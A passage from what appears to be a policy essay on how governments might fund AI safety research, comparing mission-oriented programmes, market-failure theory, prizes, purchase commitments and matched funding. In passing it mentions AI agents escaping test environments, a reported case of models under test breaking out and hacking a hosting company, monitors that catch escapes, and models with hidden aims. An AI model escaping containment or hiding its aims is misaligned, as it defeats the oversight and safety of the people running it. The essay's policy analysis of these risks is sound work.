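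AI safety involves both engineering problems and conflicts of interest. Catching an escaped agent is mostly an engineering problem, but persuading two rivals to delay profitable launches means overcoming a conflict of interest that better detection software won't end.

Thirty-five years later, Nelson returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012). They complained that economists' focus on market failures had led them to neglect mission-oriented research. They believed that well-designed missions could be very valuable, but that Apollo and the Manhattan Project were the wrong models for problems such as climate change.

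In both of those programmes the government paid for all the research, used the result and stopped when the technology worked. A low-carbon heating system, by contrast, does little for the climate until millions of households install it, and it must compete with boilers that people already own and companies already sell. Private firms will also do much of the research, so the government does not control the work or how it is used.

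A government has an advantage when it uses the results of the research it funds, because it knows what it needs, finds out quickly whether the result works, and doesn't have to persuade anyone else to buy it. The American Defense Department, for example, develops weapons and then buys them. Operation Warp Speed worked partly like this, since the American government agreed to buy Covid vaccines while companies were still developing them. Agricultural research is different, as Foray and colleagues explain, because its main users are farmers and food companies.

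This argument favours evaluation over alignment. When a public institute measures how well an unreleased model can hack, ministers and security agencies can act on the result themselves. If the institute funds a better training method instead, it relies on companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind to use it, and they may not if it makes their models slower or more expensive. However, the comparison with climate change is too pessimistic in one respect, because only a few companies build frontier models, and a regulator can deal with them far more easily than with millions of households.

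A government can also become a user of AI by buying it. A department that wants an agent to handle benefit claims could require it to stop on command in 999 trials out of 1,000 and leave the supplier to work out how. Charles Edquist and Jon Mikel Zabala-Iturriagagoitia, whose six case studies of public purchasing are summarised by Foray and colleagues, concluded that performance requirements tend to work better than detailed technical ones. But a buyer needs a deep understanding of the technology to write performance requirements, and most departments that buy AI agents will have to rely on a body like the AI Security Institute for it.

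Foray and colleagues also give advice on running a mission when someone else uses the result. They recommend long-term support for a range of competing technologies, because nobody can predict which will succeed, and wide circulation of the results. They also describe a long-running dispute at the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research funder. Members of Congress and patient groups tend to want money aimed at particular cures, while many scientists say that nobody can find a cure without first understanding the disease. The institutes fund both kinds of work. An alignment mission would have to divide its funding in a similar way between stopping the forms of cheating that researchers already know about and finding out why models cheat.

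### What the space race did for the economy

Supporters of missions often promise benefits beyond the goal itself. Mazzucato credits Apollo with spillovers ranging from software to camera phones and baby formula. The economists Kantor and Whalley have looked for the effect of such spillovers on growth. They set out their method in a working paper, *Moonshot* (2023), and published the final results under the same title in 2025.

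NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4% of federal spending. Its contractors employed 30,500 people on NASA work in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965.

NASA chose companies that were already good at this kind of work and might have grown anyway, so simply comparing places that won contracts with places that didn't would be misleading. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that a space programme needed. They searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties had already specialised in those technologies. They then compared these industries' growth with that of others, before and after the race began, using data on large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. This comparison is more reliable because Soviet engineering needs are unlikely to reflect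 which American counties were about to prosper, and because the two groups had grown at similar rates before the race.

Employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by 35% to 50% relative to other industries, Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But he and Whalley found no sign that the gains spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and little sign that companies became more productive. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents. The usual figure for government spending is 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. The effects were not much larger by the early 1990s, so there is little evidence of delayed benefits either.

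The study covers only manufacturing and leaves out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres. Ideas that spread evenly across the country would also be hard to detect by comparing counties. *Space exploration and economic growth* reports a much more favourable estimate, that the space activity of the 1960s and 1970s raised American GDP by 2.2% on average after 20 years. An estimate for the whole economy can include benefits that a county comparison misses, but the effect of space activity is harder to separate from everything else that changed in those decades. Kantor and Whalley's design is more convincing on cause and effect, and their results don't support the idea that a mission pays for itself through spin-offs.

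Whalley concludes that people should judge a mission by what its goal is worth to them. That standard suits an AI safety mission, because its value would come from preventing accidents, and spin-offs that made models more powerful would be unwelcome.

Kantor's explanation of the result is a bigger problem for the mission case. He says the space race "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development, without adding much new knowledge. In 1971 President Nixon asked for the same kind of concentrated effort against cancer, which scientists understood far less well than engineers understood rockets. If alignment depends on discoveries that nobody has made, a crash programme may mostly hire people to apply today's methods on a larger scale. The case for an Apollo-style effort is stronger where the ideas exist but the engineering has not been done, as with secure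 test environments.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

American advocates have drawn more on the language of missions than on Mazzucato's theory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo that predates the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, proposes three research priorities for the government: understanding how AI behaviour emerges, protecting AI hardware and infrastructure, and preparing for large numbers of AI agents. It also proposes a consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, in which the government would pay for staff, companies would supply models and computing credits, and universities would do basic research. A fellowship for young researchers and grant managers would cost about $40 million a year.

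The memo argues from market-failure theory. It says companies will fix a chatbot that annoys customers, but there will be gaps where research brings little immediate revenue, where companies fail to coordinate on defences against hostile states, and where several agents cause harm together and nobody knows who is liable. It suggests agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to safety research. CSIS counts roughly $3.3 billion in federal non-defence AI research, so that share would be $165 million to $330 million a year.

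The Federation of American Scientists and Mazzucato disagree sharply on how to share the rewards. Companies in the proposed consortium would keep full commercial rights to the results, which gives them a reason to join, and the government could use the results for its own purposes. But the public would get no share of any profit. A rival outside the consortium also might not get the method at all, which is a problem if the aim is to make every frontier model safer.

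Americans for Responsible Innovation published its essay after OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that models under test had broken out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In it, Aaron Dorshow asks Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act. He also asks for research programmes and "moonshots" in AI assurance, a field that includes alignment, and welcomes DARPA's AI Forge programme, which draws on both rationales. His main argument is again that competition leads companies to neglect a collective good, and he uses the term "market failure".

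His second reason is that the research is exceptionally difficult. Difficulty alone doesn't show that a market has failed, since companies often do difficult research when they expect to profit from it. Difficulty strengthens the case only when combined with Arrow's point that companies avoid risks that society as a whole could easily bear. The essay's moonshots have no stated target or date, so they are not yet missions by Mazzucato's criteria.

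A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want the ability to slow down if necessary.

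Part of the signatories' reasoning is the familiar argument about racing, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also applies to the companies. The signatories also worry about AI that automates its own development. This worry goes further because it concerns where the technology is heading and how fast. A subsidy for safety research doesn't address that, and a company can take the subsidy and still speed up.

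Of these proposals, the letter comes closest to a mission, though its signatories don't present it as one. They ask for a particular capability, and governments would be among its main users. It could also be given a goal that can be checked. For example, two governments might agree that by 2029 inspectors should be able to tell whether a large data centre is training a new model or serving customers, without seeing the company's code. An outside team could then test the inspectors with a mixture of real and disguised training runs. The signatories set no date, and governments would still have to want the tool.

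Mazzucato's own writing on AI deals more with who controls and profits from the technology than with alignment. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2022), which she wrote with three others, applies her general argument to AI and urges governments to direct the technology towards public purposes instead of only repairing the damage afterwards. It leaves open which safety research a government should fund.

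### A rival to market-failure theory or an extension of it?

Mazzucato presents her theory as a rival to market-failure theory. She thinks market-failure theory can obstruct a government that wants to transform an economy, because officials learn from it to wait for a market to fail before they act. Matthias Weber and Harald Rohracher were more conciliatory in *Legitimizing Research, Technology and Innovation Policies for Transformative Change* (2012). They kept the standard market failures and added other kinds of failure, including "directionality failure", which occurs when a society can't agree on a shared goal or steer innovation towards it. On their view, a government can use both theories.

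Market-failure theory can account for more of the argument about direction than Mazzucato allows. In the example of filters and understanding models, research went the wrong way because companies kept half the benefit of filters but only a tenth of the benefit of understanding models. A 50% subsidy for filters and a 90% subsidy for understanding models would bring spending on each to £400 million. Officials wouldn't need a mission to do this, but they would have to know both shares, which would be hard.

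Coordination is a better argument for a mission. Suppose containing AI agents requires a secure test environment, a monitor and a response service, and each is worthless without the other two. Three companies could each build one part for £100 million, and each would earn £150 million if all the parts existed. No company wants to go first, because it loses its £100 million if either of the others stays out. A government can solve this by announcing the goal and guaranteeing each company against that loss. If all three believe the guarantee, the government may never have to pay. Economists have long counted such coordination problems as market failures, so market-failure theory can also justify a mission here.

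The remaining disagreement is about who decides what is valuable. A market-failure economist tries to add up what people would pay to gain a benefit or avoid a harm. Mazzucato treats the goal as a political choice, partly because markets and earlier policies have already shaped what people want. The economist's method works well enough for an agent that deletes files, but it works badly for the question of how fast companies should automate AI research, where the scenarios Gan analysed start from a 25% chance of catastrophe in one case and 75% in another. Adding up costs and benefits can't settle that question when the estimates are so far apart, so a government that acts will be making a political choice whichever theory it cites.

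For most safety research, the mission view works better as an extension of the market-failure argument. An official could start with the research that companies leave undone, and set a goal with a deadline only where several pieces of work depend on one another and an outsider could check the result.

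## The case against directed programmes

Even when a mission has a narrow goal and an outsider can check the result, officials still have to choose which work will achieve it. Many economists doubt that they choose well. Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024), in *Seven Reasons Why Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies Seldom Work in Practice*, base their doubts on case studies ranging from homelessness in America to shipbuilding in Brazil. Their seven reasons overlap considerably, and most concern what officials know, what officials and companies stand to gain, and what the money could have achieved elsewhere.

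### Problems of knowledge

One objection is that missions can't solve "wicked" problems, which are complex, hard to define and spread over several areas of policy. The American mission to end homelessness had wide political support, more money and methods that seemed well supported by evidence, but homelessness hardly changed and officials kept postponing the targets.

Another objection is that officials often lack the information to design a mission, even when the problem is scientific. *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2023) describes President Nixon's campaign against cancer, which was supposed to deliver a cure by 1976. Sol Spiegelman, who directed cancer research at Columbia University, compared it to attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Many scientists wanted more work on prevention, but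 politicians had promised a cure.

A government that promised to solve alignment by 1 January 2032 would be in much the same position, because nobody yet knows how to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere. But the cancer campaign also led to substantial advances in basic research, as Henrekson and colleagues accept, so it is stronger evidence against setting a deadline than against funding the research.

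### Problems of incentives

Politicians and officials have interests of their own. A president who declares war on cancer gets good publicity at once, whatever happens later. According to Henrekson and colleagues, agencies that run missions tend to describe their work too favourably and to rely on positive evaluations based on weak evidence. Companies and other organised interests can also capture a programme.

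Public money can make companies careless too. In the 1990s the American government set a goal of raising home ownership to 67.5% by 2000, and relied on two government-backed companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to make mortgages cheaper. Their shareholders took the profits while taxpayers bore much of the risk, so the companies guaranteed loans to people who could not repay them. Ownership rose from 64% in 1995 to 69% in 2005, then fell back to its mid-1990s level after the financial crisis. The programme was only one cause of the crisis, but it shows that a programme can meet a measurable target and still do serious damage.

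An AI company that expected a public programme to supply its safeguards might cut its own safety staff, or launch a risky model sooner, assuming that someone else would find a fix.

### Problems of cost

Missions encourage companies to work together, which can protect the ones already in the market. The Swedish company Ericsson developed electronic telephone exchanges and early mobile telephony in close cooperation with the state telephone monopoly. By the 1980s the same monopoly was keeping innovative competitors out. A public consortium of today's frontier companies on AI safety could also keep competitors out, for example by writing a standard test that only a company with a very large computing budget can afford to run.

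The last of the seven reasons is that governments ignore opportunity cost, or what the money and people could have achieved elsewhere. Henrekson and colleagues cite a review of 49 missions, 33% of which researchers had judged successful. None of those judgements took into account what the mission actually cost or compared it with other uses of the money. Without the costs, it is also hard to say which of the failed missions were not worth trying.

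One example is Sweden's programme to build a million homes between 1965 and 1974. Builders completed 1,006,000, and Mazzucato has praised the result. Yet about 20,000 flats stood empty in the early 1970s, during a housing shortage. Henrekson and colleagues blame the shortage on rent control, which the government found politically too difficult to end, and say that planners paid too little attention to what residents wanted.

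Experienced researchers are probably the scarcest resource in AI safety. If a public programme hires 50 of them to build better monitors, they give up the research they would otherwise have done, and that loss does not appear in any budget.

In an endnote, Henrekson and colleagues say that many of these problems can arise from state intervention in general. A plain subsidy also attracts lobbyists, and officials can set it far too high if they misjudge how much of the benefit companies keep. A mission increases these risks because officials make more of the choices and have publicly promised a result, which makes stopping embarrassing.

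### Losing the signal of profit and loss

A company that makes something nobody wants loses money and has to stop. Boudreaux, in *Mission Impossible* (2026), argues that missions lack this signal, so they produce engineering successes instead of useful products. His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments paid for. It took 14 years and more than $2 billion to develop, or about $15 billion in today's money. It flew well but never made a profit for either government. Boeing gave up on a rival aircraft in 1971, after five years, a decision Boudreaux credits to market discipline.

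Boudreaux's comparison is weaker than he suggests. The American government was paying most of the development cost of Boeing's aircraft, and the project ended after Congress stopped funding it, so this is an example of a legislature abandoning a losing project. Boudreaux also acknowledges that he offers no empirical evidence on whether missions work.

His distinction between engineering success and useful success still matters for AI safety. Suppose a public laboratory builds a monitor that catches 99% of escaping agents but doubles the cost of running them. The researchers could publish a good paper, but probably no company would install the monitor. A start-up trying to sell it would have learned this from its first ten prospective customers.

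But customers can only report on what they notice and care about. They would complain about the cost of the monitor but might be happy with a cheap agent that sometimes attacks strangers' websites. Boudreaux says entrepreneurs solve social problems when it is profitable, and points to shoppers who pay for greener products. The profit motive works less well when buyers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Although profit and loss is a good test of whether people can afford to use a safety method, it is a poor test of whether the method makes anyone safer.

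Robert Atkinson, who runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects to missions on different grounds. He is happy for governments to have a targeted strategy for AI or robotics. But in *Mission-oriented innovation or mission-enabled innovation?*, he argues that missions divert innovation policy from growth and competitiveness to social goals such as cleaner oceans, while their advocates promise that nobody will have to choose between the two.

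He wants officials to ask whether a problem deserves scarce public money, whether innovation policy is the best tool for it, and whether the promised economic gains are real. Officials can avoid the last question if they do not promise economic gains from an AI safety programme. The second question is harder, because a rule or a change in liability may sometimes prevent more accidents than a research grant.

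Atkinson does support missions that serve both growth and a social goal, such as finding cheaper ways to build houses. In AI safety, this would favour research that makes models both safer and more productive. Companies already have the most reason to pay for such research, and it is also the most likely to speed up the development of more powerful models.

### Picking a firm, an approach or a problem

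"Picking winners" can mean choosing a firm, a technical approach or a problem. The sceptics' criticism is strongest when the government chooses a firm. If it gave £100 million to the AI company that officials thought would succeed, it would be competing with professional investors, who lose their own money when they are wrong. Those investors are looking for the most profitable company, which may not be the most careful one. But a safety programme rarely needs to choose a firm, because it can open its grants to everyone and publish the results.

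Technical approaches are harder to judge. Customers help to sort some of them, because they will soon abandon a coding agent that keeps deleting files. But they can't see whether a model has a hidden aim, so no company can charge extra for a model without one.

If officials don't choose among the approaches, someone else will. Research managers at the companies know the models best, but safety projects compete with the rest of the business for chips. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Demand has usually exceeded supply, so a safety experiment may have to displace a paying customer. Philanthropists don't face that pressure, but they have no profits or losses to guide them either, and most of Boudreaux's criticism also applies to them. Academic reviewers know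 the field but may prefer approaches like their own. Many sceptics would offer prizes and let the entrants choose, though somebody would still have to define the winning result.

None of these funders is clearly better at choosing research than a competent public agency, so the sceptics' argument supports having several funders. If each has a 30% chance of backing an approach that works, and three choose independently, the chance that at least one backs a working approach is 66% (1 − 0.7³). The advantage disappears if they all take the same advice. It also shrinks when funders pool their money and choose together, as the backers of the Alignment Project do, although pooling saves on administration.

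A government can hardly avoid choosing which problems to work on. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), a review of recent research, repeats Rodrik's earlier phrase that governments are "doomed to choose". A government that builds a port must put it near a copper mine or near a steelworks, and each site favours a different industry. Similarly, a safety institute that hires ten biologists has chosen to look harder at biological weapons than at hacking, whether or not anyone calls it a mission.

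In a spring 2026 reply to Rodrik, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises a fair question: who determines the public interest, and whose private interests will count as public? An AI company might well prefer a programme about criminals misusing its models to one about how carelessly it tests them. Ministers still have to choose a problem, but this is a good reason for them to defend their choice in public.

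### Can governments let losers go?

Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, thinks critics apply the wrong test. A sensible investor expects some failures, and a government whose projects all succeed has probably been too cautious. Juhász and colleagues would instead judge governments by whether they can drop failing projects. In Chile, a public-private foundation backed many ventures, and four successes, including salmon farming, are said to have covered the cost of all the rest. The American government did worse with Solyndra, which it kept supporting long after it was clear the company would never be viable. The review recommends clear benchmarks, close monitoring and an agreed procedure for reversing course.

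Juhász and colleagues also show that heavily subsidised industries would tend to perform worse even under a perfectly well-meaning government. This undermines an older argument against industrial policy. Early studies had found that pattern, and many economists concluded that the subsidies had failed or had gone to firms with political connections.

In their model, an industry's performance is (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s). Here θ is the size of the market failure, s is the subsidy, A is how well the industry would perform with no market failure, and φα(s) is the cost of the subsidy, which rises faster as the subsidy grows. If A is 100 and the cost is 50s², the best subsidy equals θ.

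| | Small market failure (θ = 0.2) | Large market failure (θ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance without a subsidy | 80 | 40 |
| Best subsidy | 20% | 60% |
| Performance with the subsidy, after its cost | 82 | 58 |

The industry with the larger subsidy still performs worse (58 against 82), although it benefited far more from subsidy. Anyone who saw only the last two rows might conclude that subsidies were harmful.

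Newer studies look for cases in which something outside the industry, such as a war, decided who got government help. Lane, who co-wrote the review, found that South Korea's drive to build up heavy industry in the 1970s raised output and productivity in the chosen industries and helped their customers. Other researchers of the same policy argue that it may have put resources in the wrong places. In North America, protected shipyards moved from wooden to metal ships, but there is little sign that the shipyards became competitive abroad.

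During the Second World War, the American government chose which technologies to back, including radar and mass-produced penicillin. Gross and Sampat found that this spending shaped where Americans invented things for decades afterwards. All of the lasting effect came from the 5% of places that had been most inventive in 1930. An AI safety programme might therefore do better to support strong existing teams than to start new ones in places with little AI research.

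Juhász and colleagues caution that many of the studies rely on accidents of history, so they are better evidence about whether support can work than about whether officials will choose well. The American government seemed able to pick technologies in a national emergency, but it may do less well in ordinary times.

Their review also reports that many of the first mechanised cotton mills in France laid out the factory floor badly, and that later mills benefited from these mistakes. An alignment method that fails can be useful in the same way if the researchers publish what went wrong. A funder should stop paying for the method but should not treat the whole grant as wasted.

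### Recognising a loser without a market

Rodrik's test assumes that officials can recognise a failure. Anyone could see Solyndra's failure in its accounts. Sceptics can reply that a field without a market has no such accounts, so the missing market that is supposed to justify public funding also removes the best evidence of whether the funding works.

The obvious substitute is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in roughly the same order, but safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. One benchmark for social bias agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, and it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report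 when they release a model.

Tests of AI agents have a similar problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that three broad agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. The correlation between two of the benchmarks was −0.64 when only seven models were compared, but +0.02, or practically zero, with all 18. An official who had seen only the smaller comparison might have cancelled a project because of a trade-off that didn't exist.

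Disagreement between safety benchmarks is sometimes harmless, since two benchmarks can measure different parts of safety and both be valid. But a funder who rewards progress on one benchmark may be paying for something that doesn't show up on the others.

A deeper difficulty is that safety is harder to demonstrate than capability. A researcher can use a few examples to show that a model can write software, but showing that it is safe requires evidence that it won't do something dangerous, even when people try to make it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a model fails are more informative than its score of 99.9%.

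This helps Rodrik's side more than it may seem to. Officials who want to drop losers need evidence of failure, and in safety research failure is much easier to demonstrate than success. One agent that slips past a monitor refutes the claim that none can. A programme could pay independent teams to try to break each method it funds, and end a grant if its researchers can't fix a broken method within a year.

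Most current methods would probably fail a severe enough test, so officials would have to decide whether a monitor that misses one escape in 20 is worth developing further. That would require expert judgement, although they would at least be judging a result rather than a proposal.

### Could safety research speed up capabilities?

One objection specific to this field is that public money for safety research may help companies build more powerful models, and so bring forward the dangers it was meant to reduce. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race.

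*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds this problem into a model of a fund for alignment research. The fund arranges deals for AI companies to share data and computing power, charges them a fee, and spends the proceeds on safety research. A share ρ of that research speeds up capabilities instead. In the model, competition can push companies to launch a system even when the expected damage outweighs the expected gain. If ρ is low enough, the research eventually makes launches safe enough that this no longer happens, though the companies may go on racing. If ρ is too high, a bigger fund doesn't help.

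Suppose that £1 million of research prevents £3 million of expected harm if it improves safety, but adds £6 million if it leaks into capabilities. A £100 million programme with a 20% leak prevents £240 million of harm and causes £120 million, so it reduces harm overall. With a 40% leak, it prevents £180 million and causes £240 million, and doubling the budget would double the net harm. Before counting the cost of the grants, the programme breaks even at a leak of one third.

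Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. Kapelko proposes to base it on work by Ren and colleagues in 2024, which found that more generally capable models also tend to rank higher on many safety benchmarks. But this correlation doesn't measure how much safety research leaks into capability. A more capable model may score better on a safety test simply because it understands the questions, and research that raises the safety score need not make the model more capable.

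Some recent evidence suggests that safety and capability are easier to separate than the objection assumes. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no link between agents' safety scores and their success at ordinary tasks, though they tested so few models that they could easily have missed a modest one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how agents fail, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than improvements in general capability alone would predict. Researchers can therefore improve safety directly, but the same research might still give a company ideas for a stronger model, which neither paper measures.

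The risk also varies with the kind of research. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about priorities for reliability and security research, and one respondent worried about work that predicts which new abilities a larger model will have. Regulators could use such a forecast to prepare, but companies could also use it to decide what to build next. That is a single opinion, but the mechanism is plausible.

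AI systems that do research themselves may be a bigger worry. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that they could speed up both safety and capability research, but that safety may gain less because its progress is harder to measure. A government might pay for an automated alignment researcher that turns out to be better at making models more powerful than at alignment. A secure test environment carries less of this risk because it mostly helps people observe a model.

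Publicly funded safety research could help developers build stronger models, even though public safety budgets are small beside what companies spend on capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback showed that an idea's effect doesn't depend on what it cost. Companies' own safety research can also advance capabilities, but companies can keep their results private. Public grants often require researchers to publish, so every developer also gets any findings that help build stronger models. A government could publish tests and monitoring methods freely and be slower to release new training methods, but some rival companies would then go without a safeguard they needed.

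## Paying for results instead of choosing projects

Officials who doubt that they can pick the right alignment method can instead decide what a safety result is worth, promise to pay that amount for it, and let companies, universities and investors work out how to produce it. Economists call this pull funding, as opposed to push funding, such as a grant, which is paid in advance. Researchers often know their chances of success better than a grant official does, and under pull funding taxpayers pay little or nothing for work that fails.

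A government can also encourage safety less directly, by giving companies tax breaks for safety research, matching their contributions to it, or requiring them to insure against accidents. These schemes also let others choose the method, though not all of them depend on results.

### Prizes

Suppose a government wants a monitor that detects when AI agents leave their test environment. It publishes the rules and offers £50 million to the first team whose monitor catches 300 escapes out of 300. Teams raise money and build monitors, an independent laboratory tests them, and the government pays the winner.

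A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning can expect £5 million on average, so it shouldn't spend more than that, and nine times out of ten it will lose whatever it spent. Few university groups can afford that risk, but an investor might pay in return for a share of the prize. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the main attraction of large prizes is that they would draw in investors and company founders who don't care about AI safety.

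In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney points out that rivals for a prize have reason to hide their early results and failures, and that several teams may pay for the same intermediate step. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners publish those results. The main prize needs the same condition, or other AI companies may never get the method.

The rules also have to be clear and stay the same. The Netflix Prize offered $1 million for a set improvement in predicting how customers would rate films, measured on test data. Three teams combined and won it after three years. The LessWrong essay contrasts this with a contest in which XPRIZE, a foundation that organises large technology prizes, changed the rules partway through. Several teams that met the published criteria then failed a subjective judging round, and nobody won the grand prize. Teams that expect to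 be treated this way will spend less on the next contest.

### Two American bills

Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, S. 3336, in December 2025. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to start at least two prize competitions within 270 days of becoming law. One is for interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions. The other is for models with adversarial robustness, meaning they resist attacks designed to make them produce wrong or harmful answers. The bill authorises $10 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2030, or about $5 million per competition before running costs.

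The bill doesn't define a winning result. For interpretability, the department would have to consider how far an entry advances broadly applicable principles, how useful it is in high-risk settings, and how likely it is to create standards. Reasonable judges could disagree on all three, so this competition would be more like a grant panel that pays afterwards than like the Netflix Prize. Judging in the robustness competition could be more exact, because the bill allows a phase in which testers attack the entries.

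The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952, which Senator Todd Young and three colleagues introduced in February 2026, is better on this point. It would set up federal "grand challenges" and require the White House science office to publish "clear targets, success metrics, and validation protocols" for each one. Its list of possible priorities includes interpretability, control and robustness, but also ship navigation and fentanyl detection, and officials could choose no safety challenges. Congress would have to provide the money separately, and the scheme would end after five years. The bill would also require a study of whether earlier federal prizes produced technology that nobody would otherwise have developed, and whether grants would have worked as well.

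Both bills were still in committee at the start of September 2026, according to the bill trackers PolicySoup and Modern Action. The first of the five budget years in S. 3336 has since ended.

### Advance purchase commitments

A prize can produce a working monitor that nobody uses. In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises, often before a product exists, to pay part of the price whenever someone buys it. Suppliers pay for the research and the factory, and recover the money only if they deliver the product.

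The promise also protects suppliers from their customers. Once a company has built a factory, a buyer can push the price down to little more than the cost of production, because the company can't get back the money it spent on the factory. Economists call this hold-up. If a company expects this, it will build too small a factory, or none. A start-up selling monitors for frontier models would be very vulnerable to hold-up, since it would have only a few possible customers.

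The best-known commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe the terms and results in *Advance Market Commitments*, though they helped design the scheme and so have some stake in its reputation.

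Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine through Gavi, an international body that supports vaccination in poorer countries, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that committed to supplying 30 million doses a year, or 15% of that need, could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It received this money as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of its doses, so over ten years it would sell about 64 million doses at $7 and the other 236 million at $3.50 or less. The designers tied the money to yearly capacity because, with a plain bonus per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

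GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later expanded those commitments. By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that it saved 700,000 lives. Gavi (2020) told its board that by 2020 a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, had joined and the price had fallen to $2.

Donors might have bought the pneumococcal vaccine without the commitment, so the number of lives saved does not measure the commitment's effect. Kremer and colleagues compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. A single comparison vaccine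 is weak evidence, and Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment.

Evaluators working for Gavi concluded that the commitment had increased supply, despite shortages in the first three or four years. They found no evidence that it had sped up research on new vaccines. This isn't surprising, because suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. The scheme is therefore a good precedent for getting a nearly finished safety tool into use, but not for discovering an alignment method.

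The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the price was too high because the designers knew too little about manufacturers' costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that a price set too low does more damage. By their calculation, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse, though this depends on what else the savings could have bought. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less. An official who commits to buying safety tools would not have to choose how they are developed, but would face the same difficulty in setting a price.

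For products that are further from completion, Kremer and colleagues see buyers' own payments as an important test of whether anyone wants the product. If the government paid half the price only when an AI company paid the other half, taxpayers would pay nothing for the monitor that catches 99% of escaping agents but doubles the cost of running them, unless a company wanted it. But an unused monitor protects no one, so a government that needs companies to use it would still have to require it by law.

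### Tax credits and matched funding

With a research tax credit, a company chooses its own safety research and deducts a share of the cost from its tax bill. At a rate of 30%, £10 million of research costs the company £7 million, whether or not the research succeeds. The scheme is simple to run, but tax officials have to decide what counts as safety research, and companies will want to claim for work they already do to sell products. A company with no taxable profit gains nothing unless the government pays the credit in cash.

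Matched funding is more selective. In the simplest version, a government adds £1 to every £1 that a company gives to a project. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes quadratic matching, which favours projects with several backers. AI developers decide which projects to support and how much to give. The government then tops up each project to a total of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

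where c₁ to cₙ are the developers' contributions. If one developer gives £4 million, the total is (√4)², or £4 million, and the government adds nothing. If four developers give £1 million each, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or £16 million, and the government adds £12 million. Research that helps a single company gets no public money, while research that many companies value gets a lot.

The formula can also spare officials a calculation. In the earlier worked example, an 80% subsidy raised research to its best level of £400 million, but officials had to know that the company captured a fifth of the benefit. Suppose that five developers each receive a fifth of the benefit of 40√x, where x is the project's total funding in millions of pounds. When they all give the same amount, an extra £1 from one developer adds about £5 to the project. Each therefore keeps giving until another £1 million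 of research is worth £0.2 million to it, which happens when 4/√x = 0.2, or x = 400. Each developer gives £16 million and the government adds £320 million. The total and the public share are the same as before, without anyone having to tell the government what the research was worth.

However, the formula counts only benefits to the contributors. If half the benefit goes to outsiders, each developer receives a tenth of the total and gives £4 million, and the project gets £100 million, a quarter of the best level.

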